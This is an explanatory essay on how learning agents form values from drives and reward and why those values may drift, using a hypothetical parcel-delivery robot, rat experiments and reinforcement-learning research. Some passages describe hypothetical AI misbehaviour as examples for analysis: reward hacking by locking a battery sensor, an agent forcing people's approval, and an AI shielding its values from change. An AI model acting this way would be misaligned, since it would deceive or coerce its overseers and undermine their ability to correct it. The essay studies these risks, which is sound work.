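# How learning agents come to have values, and why those values may change as they keep learning

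## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in them, such as a rat, a person, or a language model that can run code or steer a robot. Many agents also learn, meaning that what happens to them changes how they choose later. People who build artificial agents tend to talk about an agent's values (roughly, its lasting preferences) as something the designer puts in before release and can test then. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, takes a different view in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on artificial general intelligence (machines with the broad competence of an animal or a person). He treats values as implicit biases that affect everything an agent does. They depend on how the agent perceives the world, its drives, its model of how the world works, and what it can do there.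 He argues that nobody can fully foresee values that arise this way, and that they could change as the agent learns.

The argument is that values emerge from things that change, so values may change too. Minai gives the most detail on how those things change. In his account, drives shift with ageing, injury, context and learning. An agent discovers new possibilities for action, loses some through damage, and gains others by practising or picking up a tool. Its model of the world improves for as long as it learns. He considers lifelong learning part of general intelligence, because an agent that stopped learning would have an increasingly outdated model of a changing world.

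The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Suppose, crudely, that one could measure how strongly an agent holds some value as a number $v$, and that $v=f(p,d,w,a)$, a function of its perception, drives, world model and possibilities for action. Small changes in these then shift the value by about

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial p}\Delta p+\frac{\partial f}{\partial d}\Delta d+\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Delta w+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\Delta a.$$

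Minai gives good reasons to think that $\Delta p$, $\Delta d$, $\Delta w$ and $\Delta a$ are not all zero. He gives no reason to think that the derivatives are large, and an agent could learn for years while a particular value hardly moved. "May change" leaves open how fast and how far. (Minai himself hopes that teaching ethics to an agent in stages, from the beginning of its training, would make its values very hard to erase. In these terms he hopes for small derivatives.)

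Minai reports no experiment. He argues from animals and people, who learn all their lives and whom nobody expects to behave perfectly. The one empirical result on machine values that he relies on is a report by Mazeika and colleagues that language models develop coherent, sometimes objectionable preferences as they grow larger. That result is relevant to whether values emerge, but it does not show how a single model's values change as it keeps learning. The analogy with animals is also limited, as Minai largely acknowledges. He expects future agents to differ from every animal in body, needs and abilities, and the more they differ, the less we can infer from a dog or a child about how stable their values will be. His standard of "bounded" alignment, behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost always, is meant for those future agents rather than the language models of 2025, which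 he considered passive systems without drives of their own.

### A robot, and some vocabulary

A hypothetical battery-powered robot that carries parcels around a large office building can illustrate most of the terms. Its engineers gave it one drive, to keep its battery near 80 per cent. A *drive* is a source of motivation, like hunger or curiosity, that makes some outcomes rewarding before the agent has learned anything. *Reward* is the signal that the learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken what the agent just did or thought. The robot's reward goes up when its charge moves towards 80 per cent and down when the charge moves away.

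The building has five charging docks, and the one beside the loading bay is fast and usually free. After some months, the robot plans its rounds to finish near that dock, waits for it even when another is free, and takes the long corridor that passes it. The robot has acquired a *value*, which is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations.

A value is different from a *value function*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward from a situation, such as the number the robot's software attaches to standing at the loading bay with 30 per cent charge. These estimates may well produce the robot's value, but the two can differ. A *goal* is narrower than either. It is the particular outcome the agent is pursuing now, such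 as reaching the dock before three o'clock.

The robot's *world model* is what it has learned about how the building works, such as the map, the queues at the lifts and how long each dock takes. It uses this model to predict and plan. An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that an environment makes possible for an agent with a given body, tools and skills. For example, a socket makes charging possible only for a robot with the right plug.

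A *non-stationary environment* is one whose rules or payoffs change over time, as the robot's would if the building's managers moved the docks around or rationed the power. *Continual learning* is learning that continues during use instead of ending before release. *Value change* is any lasting change in what the robot values, good or bad, and *value drift* is value change that nobody intended. *Goal drift* is a gradual departure from an assigned goal during a task. For example, the robot might set out with a parcel for the sixth floor, make a series of small detours, and stop delivering by evening, possibly without any change in its lasting values.

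Three more terms name troubles that an observer could easily mistake for value change:

- *Specification gaming* is getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. If the engineers carelessly pay reward for every recharge, the robot may spin its wheels to empty the battery and then charge again.
- *Goal misgeneralisation* is competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Every dock in the training building stood under a green lamp, and in the next building the robot drives with great skill to a green exit sign.
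- An *ontological crisis* is the loss of a goal's clear meaning when the agent replaces the concepts in which the goal was stated. The robot learns a better map, made of wireless power fields, and the new map contains nothing that is quite a dock.

In the wheel-spinning and exit-sign cases, the robot's values may not have changed. The flaw was already there at release, and new conditions exposed it.

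### Two meanings of "emergent"

When Minai calls values emergent, he could mean either that no designer wrote them in or that no designer could have predicted them. The robot's preference for the loading bay is emergent only in the first sense. Its code contains nothing about a loading bay, but anyone with the floor plan and a week of queue data could have guessed that it would end up charging there.

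Minai needs both senses, and he argues separately for unpredictability. He says that the agent and its environment are complex systems that keep changing each other, so no tester can list the situations the agent will meet or work out what it will do in each. This argument is persuasive about single acts but less so about values, because a disposition that holds across many situations can be easier to predict than any one act it produces. For example, it is much easier to predict which dock the robot will favour by Christmas than which route it will take next Tuesday at eleven.

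How far ahead we can predict is then a matter of degree, and we can try to measure it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues take roughly this view in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). They want testers to run learning systems through many simulated histories before release, and then to forecast how each released copy will change. They grant that this forecasting may face the same obstacles as forecasting other dynamical systems.

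### What a system carries over

A system can change its values after release only if it carries something over from earlier interactions. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system after turn $t$ of session $s$ by an internal state $z_{s,t}$, and its response to an input $x$ as a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},x)$. In a *frozen system* the state always stays at $z_{0,0}$, so every copy has the same distribution of answers to the same question every day. They distinguish three ways the state can change, illustrated here with the robot and a broken dock.

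| Level | What experience alters | How long the change lasts | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Drives to the broken dock every time |
| In-context | The material in the model's working view, its context window | Until the session ends | Avoids the dock for the rest of the shift and tries it again next morning |
| Storage-based | An external store, such as a file of notes | Across sessions | Writes "dock 3 broken" in a log and reads the log each morning |
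| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters, such as the weights of its neural network | Across sessions, with no note to delete | Has a network that now rates dock 3 lower |

Any chatbot that uses what a user typed five minutes ago is learning in context. The memory features of current assistants are storage-based. When Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote, updating weights automatically from experience after release was still mostly a research topic. They exclude deliberate one-off retraining and new product versions because a person decides to make those changes. The levels also combine, and copies of one system diverge as they interact with different users. A system's choices also affect what it encounters next. For example, a robot that always charges at the loading bay will never find out that the new dock on the third floor is faster.

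Researchers differ on whether a change stored only in a file counts as lasting. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) count only changes to the weights. They define a lasting state as one that survives a fresh start, without any memory file. One of their examples is an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored in the high range on a clinical anxiety questionnaire after reading a story about an ambush or a car accident. The weights never changed, and starting a new conversation removes both the story and its effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues, by contrast, count the external store as part of the system. If the robot's preference for the loading bay were stored entirely in its log, they would say that the system had changed, while Schulz and Scheuber would say that the machine had not.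 People who share a building with the robot will care whether the system has changed, but an engineer who wonders whether deleting a file will remove the preference will care about the weights.

### Values, beliefs and skills

Suppose the robot stops visiting the loading bay. It may no longer favour that dock, it may believe the dock is broken, it may have got worse at the tight turn in the corridor, or somebody may have locked a door. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish these as matters of propensity (what a system tends to do), factual knowledge, capability and affordance, respectively. A value is a kind of propensity, so only a change in what the robot favours is a value change.

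Skill is the easiest of the rival explanations to check. Schulz and Scheuber define an ability as what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, so an experimenter can test for one by requesting or rewarding the behaviour and seeing whether the machine produces it. They also recommend comparing the machine with an identical copy that did not go through the same history, and repeating the runs because models choose their words and moves partly at random. A change in a questionnaire score can't show whether an ability, a disposition, or both have changed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out a similar confound in research on agents' goals, since an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may simply lack the ability. The study therefore begins with standard capability tests, then rearranges the agent's grid world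 in ways that keep the task equally hard.

Beliefs are trickier, but psychologists have a good test for them. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free, whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group of rats an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe a way to create such an aversion. Their rats worked for sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made them ill when they ate the pellets. Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave their rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than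 those with an aversion to the free food.

Later sessions confirmed that the control rats had an aversion of about the same strength, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. And because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not learn from tasting it that pressing had become a bad idea. They must have combined their earlier knowledge that this lever brings that food with their new knowledge that the food is unpleasant. Both groups had learned the same thing about the lever, but the value of the outcome differed between them.

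A companion test changes the animal's belief that pressing the lever brings food, but not how much the food is worth to it. Experimenters keep giving the food but no longer make it depend on the lever, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that the animals then press less. *Actions and Habits* (2018) uses the two tests together to define goal-directed action, and habits fail this joint test. A goal-directed action rests on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings it about.

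An animal acting from habit would keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and in this case its value function differs from what it values. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the usual formal account of goal-directed control and habit. Goal-directed control is model-based, meaning the agent uses its world model to work out afresh what each act would bring. Habit is model-free, meaning the agent looks up a stored estimate of the act's value, which was accurate when it was formed. If the food becomes unpleasant, that estimate falls only after the animal has pressed the lever, eaten the food and disliked it.

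Passing the test does not prove that a rat plans, though. A halfway scheme, the successor representation, stores in a table $M(s,s')$ how much each later situation $s'$ tends to follow from the present one, $s$, and multiplies by the current rewards:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

When $R$ changes, the estimate $V$ changes at once, without planning. The early devaluation experiments changed only the reward, so their results fit this scheme as well as they fit full planning.

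A new value also need not affect all of an animal's behaviour at once. Balleine and colleagues had 16 thirsty rats press a lever and pull a chain, in one order or the other, to earn sugar solution. Half the rats got the lithium injection straight afterwards and half got it six hours later, a delay that leaves the sugar's appeal intact. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats injected promptly did the first action as often as the others but did the second, which was nearer the reward, less often. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats got the prompt injection and half then tasted the sugar again. Those rats did less of the first action, but the taste made no difference to the second. So for a while, one of a rat's actions can reflect the sugar's old value while another reflects its new one. An investigator who recorded only the first action in the first experiment would have reported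 no change, so it seems wise to watch more than one kind of choice in machines too.

To apply the devaluation test to the robot, an experimenter fully charges one copy by cable, leaves an identical copy at 30 per cent, cuts the power to every dock, and watches where each one goes. If the full robot ignores the loading bay, it had been going there for the charge. If it goes there anyway, something else is moving it, perhaps an outdated estimate in its value function or a preference for the dock for its own sake, and the test cannot tell these two apart.

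### What behaviour leaves open

That gap is one case of a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were thinking about machines that try to infer what people want, but their mathematics covers any agent. They split the agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a pair $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them fit. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Knowing what an agent would do in every situation therefore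 does not rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit any behaviour at all. Applied to the robot:

- It wants nothing (its reward is zero everywhere), and its planner would send it to the loading bay whatever it wanted.
- It wants, at every moment, exactly what it does. Each action it takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and it greedily picks the best.
- It detests everything it does, and its planner reliably picks the worst option.

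Armstrong and Mindermann show that these silly pairs can't be ruled out by preferring simple explanations, which is the usual method. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, and each of the silly pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond that, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Worse, if $(p,R)$ fits then so does $(-p,-R)$, where the planner $-p$ treats every reward as its negative. The programs for the two pairs are almost the same length, yet the pairs ascribe opposite wants to the agent.

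This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible answer could be the shortest program. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex than silly ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people disagree about which choices are mistakes. The basic theorem depends on neither the assumption nor the conjecture. Watching an agent in more environments removes some of the milder ambiguities about what it wants, but it need not remove this one.

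The theorem implies that a change in behaviour does not by itself show a change in values. Suppose the robot behaves according to $\pi_1$ in spring and $\pi_2$ in autumn. For any reward function $R$, there are planners $p_1$ and $p_2$ with $p_1(R)=\pi_1$ and $p_2(R)=\pi_2$, so the robot's behaviour is always consistent with its wants staying the same while its beliefs or reasoning changed. If the spring planner could produce $\pi_2$ from some reward function, the behaviour is also consistent with its reasoning staying the same while its wants changed.

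An assumption from outside the record breaks the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The most common is that the agent is *noisily rational*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so that it errs often but without a pattern. But people tend to repeat particular mistakes, and under this assumption a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer those along with the preferences. People largely agree about what their colleagues want and where they are being foolish, so they must already share some such assumptions.

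Adams and Dickinson also relied on assumptions. They assumed that the illness changed how much the rats valued the food but not how they made choices, which the control group makes easy to believe. They also assumed that rats work for what they like and not for what they hate. I doubt anyone will dispute that, but no amount of data on lever pressing could establish it.

A robot's values are somewhat easier to study. Engineers can save a copy of the robot in spring, give it the same map and battery level as the autumn robot, and see whether the two still choose differently. They can also examine the robot's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* pairs behavioural tests with probes, which test whether goal-related information can be read out of a model's internal activity. Someone still has to decide which patterns of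 activity count as wanting something. The engineers also know the robot's drive, because they wrote it. But a drive to keep the battery near 80 per cent includes nothing about a loading bay, so the robot had to learn the connection between the two.

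## How do drives turn into learned values?

Getting from a battery reading to a fondness for the loading bay takes two steps. The robot's software has to turn the reading into reward, and it has to credit the places and actions that led to the reward. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, covered the first step: outcomes reward an animal insofar as they reduce its needs. But people work for money and animals respond to a light that predicts food, and Hull could not explain why, since neither money nor a light reduces any need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, repaired the theory by joining it to reinforcement learning. (Homeostasis is the upkeep of a steady internal state.)

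### From a need to a reward

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body at time $t$ as a list $H_t$ of quantities $h_{i,t}$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from the set points:

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}$$

An outcome that changes the body by $K_t$ earns a reward equal to the fall in the drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

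The free parameters $m$ and $n$ set how steeply the drive increases as the body moves away from its set points. The robot regulates only its charge, so with $m=1$ and $n=2$ its drive is the squared distance between its charge and the set point. If we measure charge in units of 8 percentage points, the set point of 80 per cent is 10 units. Suppose a dock visit always adds 2 units.

| Charge on arrival | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
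|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 25 | 24 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At charge 9, the visit takes the robot from one unit below its set point to one unit above, so the visit is worth nothing. The dock always delivers two units, but their value can be 24 or negative, depending only on the robot's state.

Other choices of $m$ and $n$ fit animals better. When $n>m>1$, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and an unmet need lowers the reward for meeting a different one, which agrees with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. With $m=1$, separate drives add up, so if the engineers gave the robot a second drive to keep its motors cool, charging would be worth as much when the motors were overheating as when they were cold.

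For this kind of reward to keep a body steady, the agent also has to discount the future, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove in continuous time that an agent which then collects as much reward as it can also keeps its discounted deviations as small as it can. In separate time steps the proof is one line of algebra:

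$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, so it can raise the left side only by lowering its future drives. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end.

For example, compare two plans that take the robot from charge 6 to charge 8 in three steps. One charges the battery first (6, 8, 10, 8) and the other drains it first (6, 4, 6, 8). Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 12. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first earns 12.36 and the second 7.72. This reward also removes the incentive to drain the battery by wheel-spinning, because a robot at its set point that drains 2 units loses 4 and can only earn the same 4 back later.

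The model is weakest at $K_t$, the effect of an outcome on the body, because an animal cannot wait for digestion to learn how a meal affected it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates this effect from taste and smell. This would explain an old experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Conversely, saccharin can be rewarding because it tastes of calories that it doesn't contain. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus to the reward for very tasty food. A simulated animal that starts 50 units below its set point then settles above it. In all these cases the animal comes to favour what its reward signal responds to, which need not be what its body lacks. Similarly, if the robot computed its reward from a "charging" message sent by the dock, it would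 learn to favour a dock that sent the message without supplying any power.

This evidence consists of simulations that reproduce the pattern of earlier animal experiments. They show that drive reduction plus learning can produce such behaviour, but not whether brains compute reward this way. Other researchers have since applied the theory to dopamine responses (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023) and to artificial agents with deep neural networks (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, 2024).

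### How value moves back from the charge to the dock

The usual method for crediting what led to a reward is temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from situation $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it corrects its value function $V$, which here estimates discounted reward:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

The prediction error, in brackets, is the reward the agent just got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago. The step size $\alpha$ is the share of this error that the agent corrects in one update.

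Suppose that on every trip the robot turns into the long corridor, sees the dock, and then plugs in at charge 6, which earns it a reward of 12 and ends the trip. All value estimates start at 0, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and we ignore the charge the robot uses on the way. On the first trip the corridor's value stays at 0 because the sight of the dock is still worth 0. When the robot plugs in, the error is 12, so the value of the sight of the dock rises by a tenth of that, to 1.2. On the second trip the sight of the dock is already worth 1.2, so the corridor's value rises by $0.1\times0.9\times1.2=0.108$, even though the robot has never received a reward there. The value of the sight of the dock then rises to $1.2+0.1\times(12-1.2)=2.28$.

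| After trip | Sight of the dock | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 7.82 | 2.85 |
| 50 | 11.94 | 10.44 |

The two estimates are heading for 12 and 10.8. By the fiftieth trip, the error when the charge arrives is about 0.07, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. But it can now learn from the sight of the dock. If the robot tries an unfamiliar turn by the lifts and the dock comes into view, the error is about 10.7 before any current flows, and the robot becomes more likely to take that turn again. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) use the term secondary reward for something that predicts a reward and comes to work as a reward itself. Keramati and Gutkin use the same idea to explain money and the light that predicts food.

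A robot that steers by these numbers seeks the dock itself, in the sense that it does not work out each time that docks lead to charge. But the dock's value still depends on the charge in the long run. If the engineers cut the power to that dock, each wasted trip lowers the value of seeing the dock by a tenth, and after seven trips less than half remains. If someone locks the corridor instead, the estimate stays at 11.94 indefinitely.

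Whether a fully charged robot still heads for the dock depends on whether its software includes battery charge in the situations it learns about. Keramati and Gutkin have the agent learn over internal and external states together, so "dock in sight at charge 6" and "dock in sight at charge 9" would get separate value estimates. If an engineer left out the charge to save memory, the robot would have one blended estimate for both and would visit the dock even on a full battery, like a rat acting from habit. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends the theory differently, by modelling how the state of the body modulates values the animal has already learned.

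Learning can even make an agent act against its drive for a while. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, while their temperature was still normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, because a small deviation now is less bad than the larger one that follows if it does nothing. Hull's theory had no explanation for this, and an observer who knew only the animal's drive and its present temperature would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

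### Where drives come from

Natural selection gave animals their drives, as engineers gave the robot its drive. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. They put simulated creatures in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees for shelter, and walls. Each creature inherits two small neural networks. The action network turns what the creature senses into a move, and learning adjusts this network throughout the creature's life. The evaluation network turns the same sensory input into a single number rating how good the creature's situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. When the number rises, the creature becomes more likely to repeat its last move, and when it falls, less likely.

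The creatures come to value plants through natural selection. A creature whose evaluation network rates the wrong things highly learns to do the wrong things and tends to die before it reproduces. The learning signal is the change in the evaluation, $E_t-E_{t-1}$, which has the same form as drive reduction with $E$ in place of $-D$. But $E$ also depends on what the creature sees, so its descendants can inherit a liking for the look of a plant, which the robot would have to learn.

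Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone. They also followed one successful population far beyond the original time limit. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes two effects that appeared in the original work over more than three million steps. In the Baldwin effect, creatures at first had to learn to approach plants, but selection gradually made this behaviour innate in their descendants. In shielding, inherited behaviour became good enough that selection no longer weeded out bad learning machinery. A lineage can then carry a harmful drive for a long time with no ill effect, until the inherited behaviour stops working.

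The original paper gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests and left out many of its settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each type of creature. They stopped every trial at 2,000 steps and measured how long the population lasted.

| Creatures with neural networks | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
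| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Creatures with both learning and evolution again lasted longest, though by only about 60 steps, while evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The 2,000-step cap probably explains much of that, since it leaves little time for selection to work. It's harder to explain why learning alone did so well. Creatures without inheritance presumably start with evaluation networks that selection has never tuned, so it isn't clear what they could usefully learn. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not discuss this. They also tried creatures that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. Those lasted 1,277 steps with learning and evolution and 1,149 with learning alone, so in this world the form of the learner mattered more than whether evolution had shaped it. The paper is a preprint, and its results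 need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Why the best drive may not resemble its purpose

Ackley and Littman's simulation lets selection produce an evaluation but does not specify which evaluation would be best. Singh and colleagues define that. For a given agent $A$, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over the environments in which the agent might live:

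$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of possible reward functions, $h$ is the agent's whole history of learning under reward $r$ in a randomly drawn environment, and $F$ turns that history into a fitness score. The agent learns from $r$ and never sees $F$. In the experiments, the agents used Q-learning, which is related to the temporal-difference rule above. Q-learning stores an estimate for each action in each situation. The agents usually took the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise took a random one.

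The first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating stopped hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after it drank, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

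Fitness depended on not being hungry, but a reward function that rewarded only that did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. Thirst therefore reduced a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and if it was too large, the agents drank often and did not eat enough.

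The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step, while the box was half-open. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could earn fitness in that time. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than other situations. Its agents learned to open boxes while the boxes were empty, and they began eating at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward first had to discover that boxes were worth opening. Someone who watched the successful agents during the first half of their lives would have listed opening boxes among their values, with no reason to guess that the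 search had selected them for eating.

An agent with unlimited time and a perfect memory could presumably learn with fitness as its reward, but these agents learned in small steps from a single life, exploring at random, and fitness came too late or too rarely for them to learn much from it. The best reward is given for something that happens earlier and more often in the chain of events that leads to fitness. It therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on its purpose, and a better learner might need a different reward for the same job. The engineers want the robot to deliver parcels, and a charged battery helps it do that, just as water helps the agents eat.

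Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing every candidate in a small set, in tiny worlds, with the learning settings that suited each candidate best. Their results therefore show that the best reward can look unlike fitness, but not that natural selection would find it. They also point out that the drive captures what is true in every environment, such as that water helps you eat, while the value function captures what is true only locally, such as which corner has the water. This fits the robot well, since its drive can reflect the fact that docks supply charge and its value function can reflect which dock is usually free.

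### Does the agent come to want reward?

A robot that learns from its battery reading might come to value docks, a charged battery, or just the reading. Suppose its software computes reward from the reading, and a maintenance menu lets the robot lock the reading at 10. When the true charge is 3, locking the reading immediately gives a reward of 49. Visiting a dock gives only 24, and the charge then starts to fall again, while a locked reading never falls. If the robot locks the reading, its battery soon goes flat.

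Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. This idea is also a starting point for shard theory, an account of how human values form. The update rule shows why it is plausible. Reward enters the rule as a number that raises or lowers the estimates for whatever the robot has just encountered. The robot has encountered corridors and docks, so its estimates favour those. It has never opened the menu, so the reward it would get there, however large, has had no effect on what it values.

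*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the same kind of rule but raises a different worry. It describes a hypothetical "brain-like" AI in which two learning processes run all the time. One improves the world model, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other, temporal-difference learning or something similar, adjusts desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including any mistakes its designers made. If people's approval is part of the reward, an agent whose desires match it closely enough may force people to approve.

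Both accept that reward changes an agent through updates like these, but they disagree about how far the updates will reach. That depends first on exploration. Q-learning converges on the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Random exploration is a slow way to do that. If the robot picks one of four moves at random a tenth of the time, it makes any particular move that it doesn't currently favour once in 40 tries, and a particular run of five such moves about once in a hundred million.

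The simulations already described are good evidence that an agent can leave much of its world unexplored. After learning, the agent in the food-and-water world mostly went up and down between the two corners. Singh and colleagues report that its choices in the other two rooms were still mostly random, even though the world had only 36 squares and the agent lived for 75,000 steps. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that moved up and down a single bodily scale, starting 30 units from its set point. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units away, because it turned back each time its first small steps in the wrong direction were punished. The rewards assigned to states beyond 40 therefore had no influence on what it learned. These are small simulations with simple learners, but they show that training can be long and still incomplete.

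Byrnes is right about agents that keep learning. The value of seeing the dock was 7.82 after ten trips and 11.94 after fifty, and more trips can only bring it closer to 12, provided the reward function doesn't change. Accidents can also lead the robot to value new places. If the sensor sticks at 10 while the robot is waiting by the lift with a true charge of 3, a single update raises the value of waiting there by 4.9, about four times as much as the first dock visit raised the value of the dock. If the robot then returns to the lift and finds that the sensor often sticks there, it moves closer to valuing the sensor reading. Such accidents will happen if the robot has enough time and never stops exploring.

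Foresight can lead a robot to the menu or away from it. A robot that plans with a world model could discover the menu without stumbling on it, but it would judge the imagined result by its current values. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a later post by Byrnes, makes this point about planning agents in general: they rate their plans with the learned value function rather than the reward function, and although training brings the two closer together, they differ in unfamiliar situations. A robot that values the loading bay might correctly predict that using the menu would leave it stranded in a corridor with a flat battery, and reject the plan. If the robot instead already valued the reading, planning would lead it to the menu much faster than chance would.

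An agent that understands its own learning can also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes gives the example that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He accepts that a capable AI might do the same. He lists another of Turner's essays from 2022 among the hopeful versions of this idea, in which an AI with good values keeps them from drifting, though an AI with bad values could protect its values just as well.

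Turner's conclusion holds for an agent that stops learning early or never tries the exploit, whether because it explores too little or because it foresees how the exploit would change its desires. Byrnes's conclusion holds for an agent that keeps learning, explores widely, and either doesn't foresee that change or doesn't mind it. Nobody knows yet which description fits a capable planner over years of use, because Byrnes is writing about a machine that does not exist and the simulated agents here had no understanding of their own learning.

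Deliberately limiting the updates would not solve the problem either, because in Byrnes's terms harmful updates to desires cause specification gaming, while missing ones cause goal misgeneralisation. He considers the result of very long training at least somewhat predictable, since one can read the reward function and work out what would score well. With shorter training, the result depends more on the order of events. For example, a robot that stopped learning after its first week might always favour the dock it found first.

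## Do human values form in this way?

The robot and the simulated creatures pursue very few things, so they are an easier test than people for an account that explains values through drives and reward. People want juice, friendship, fair taxes and the respect of their colleagues, and researchers usually cite them as the example of a learner with rich values.

### Shard theory

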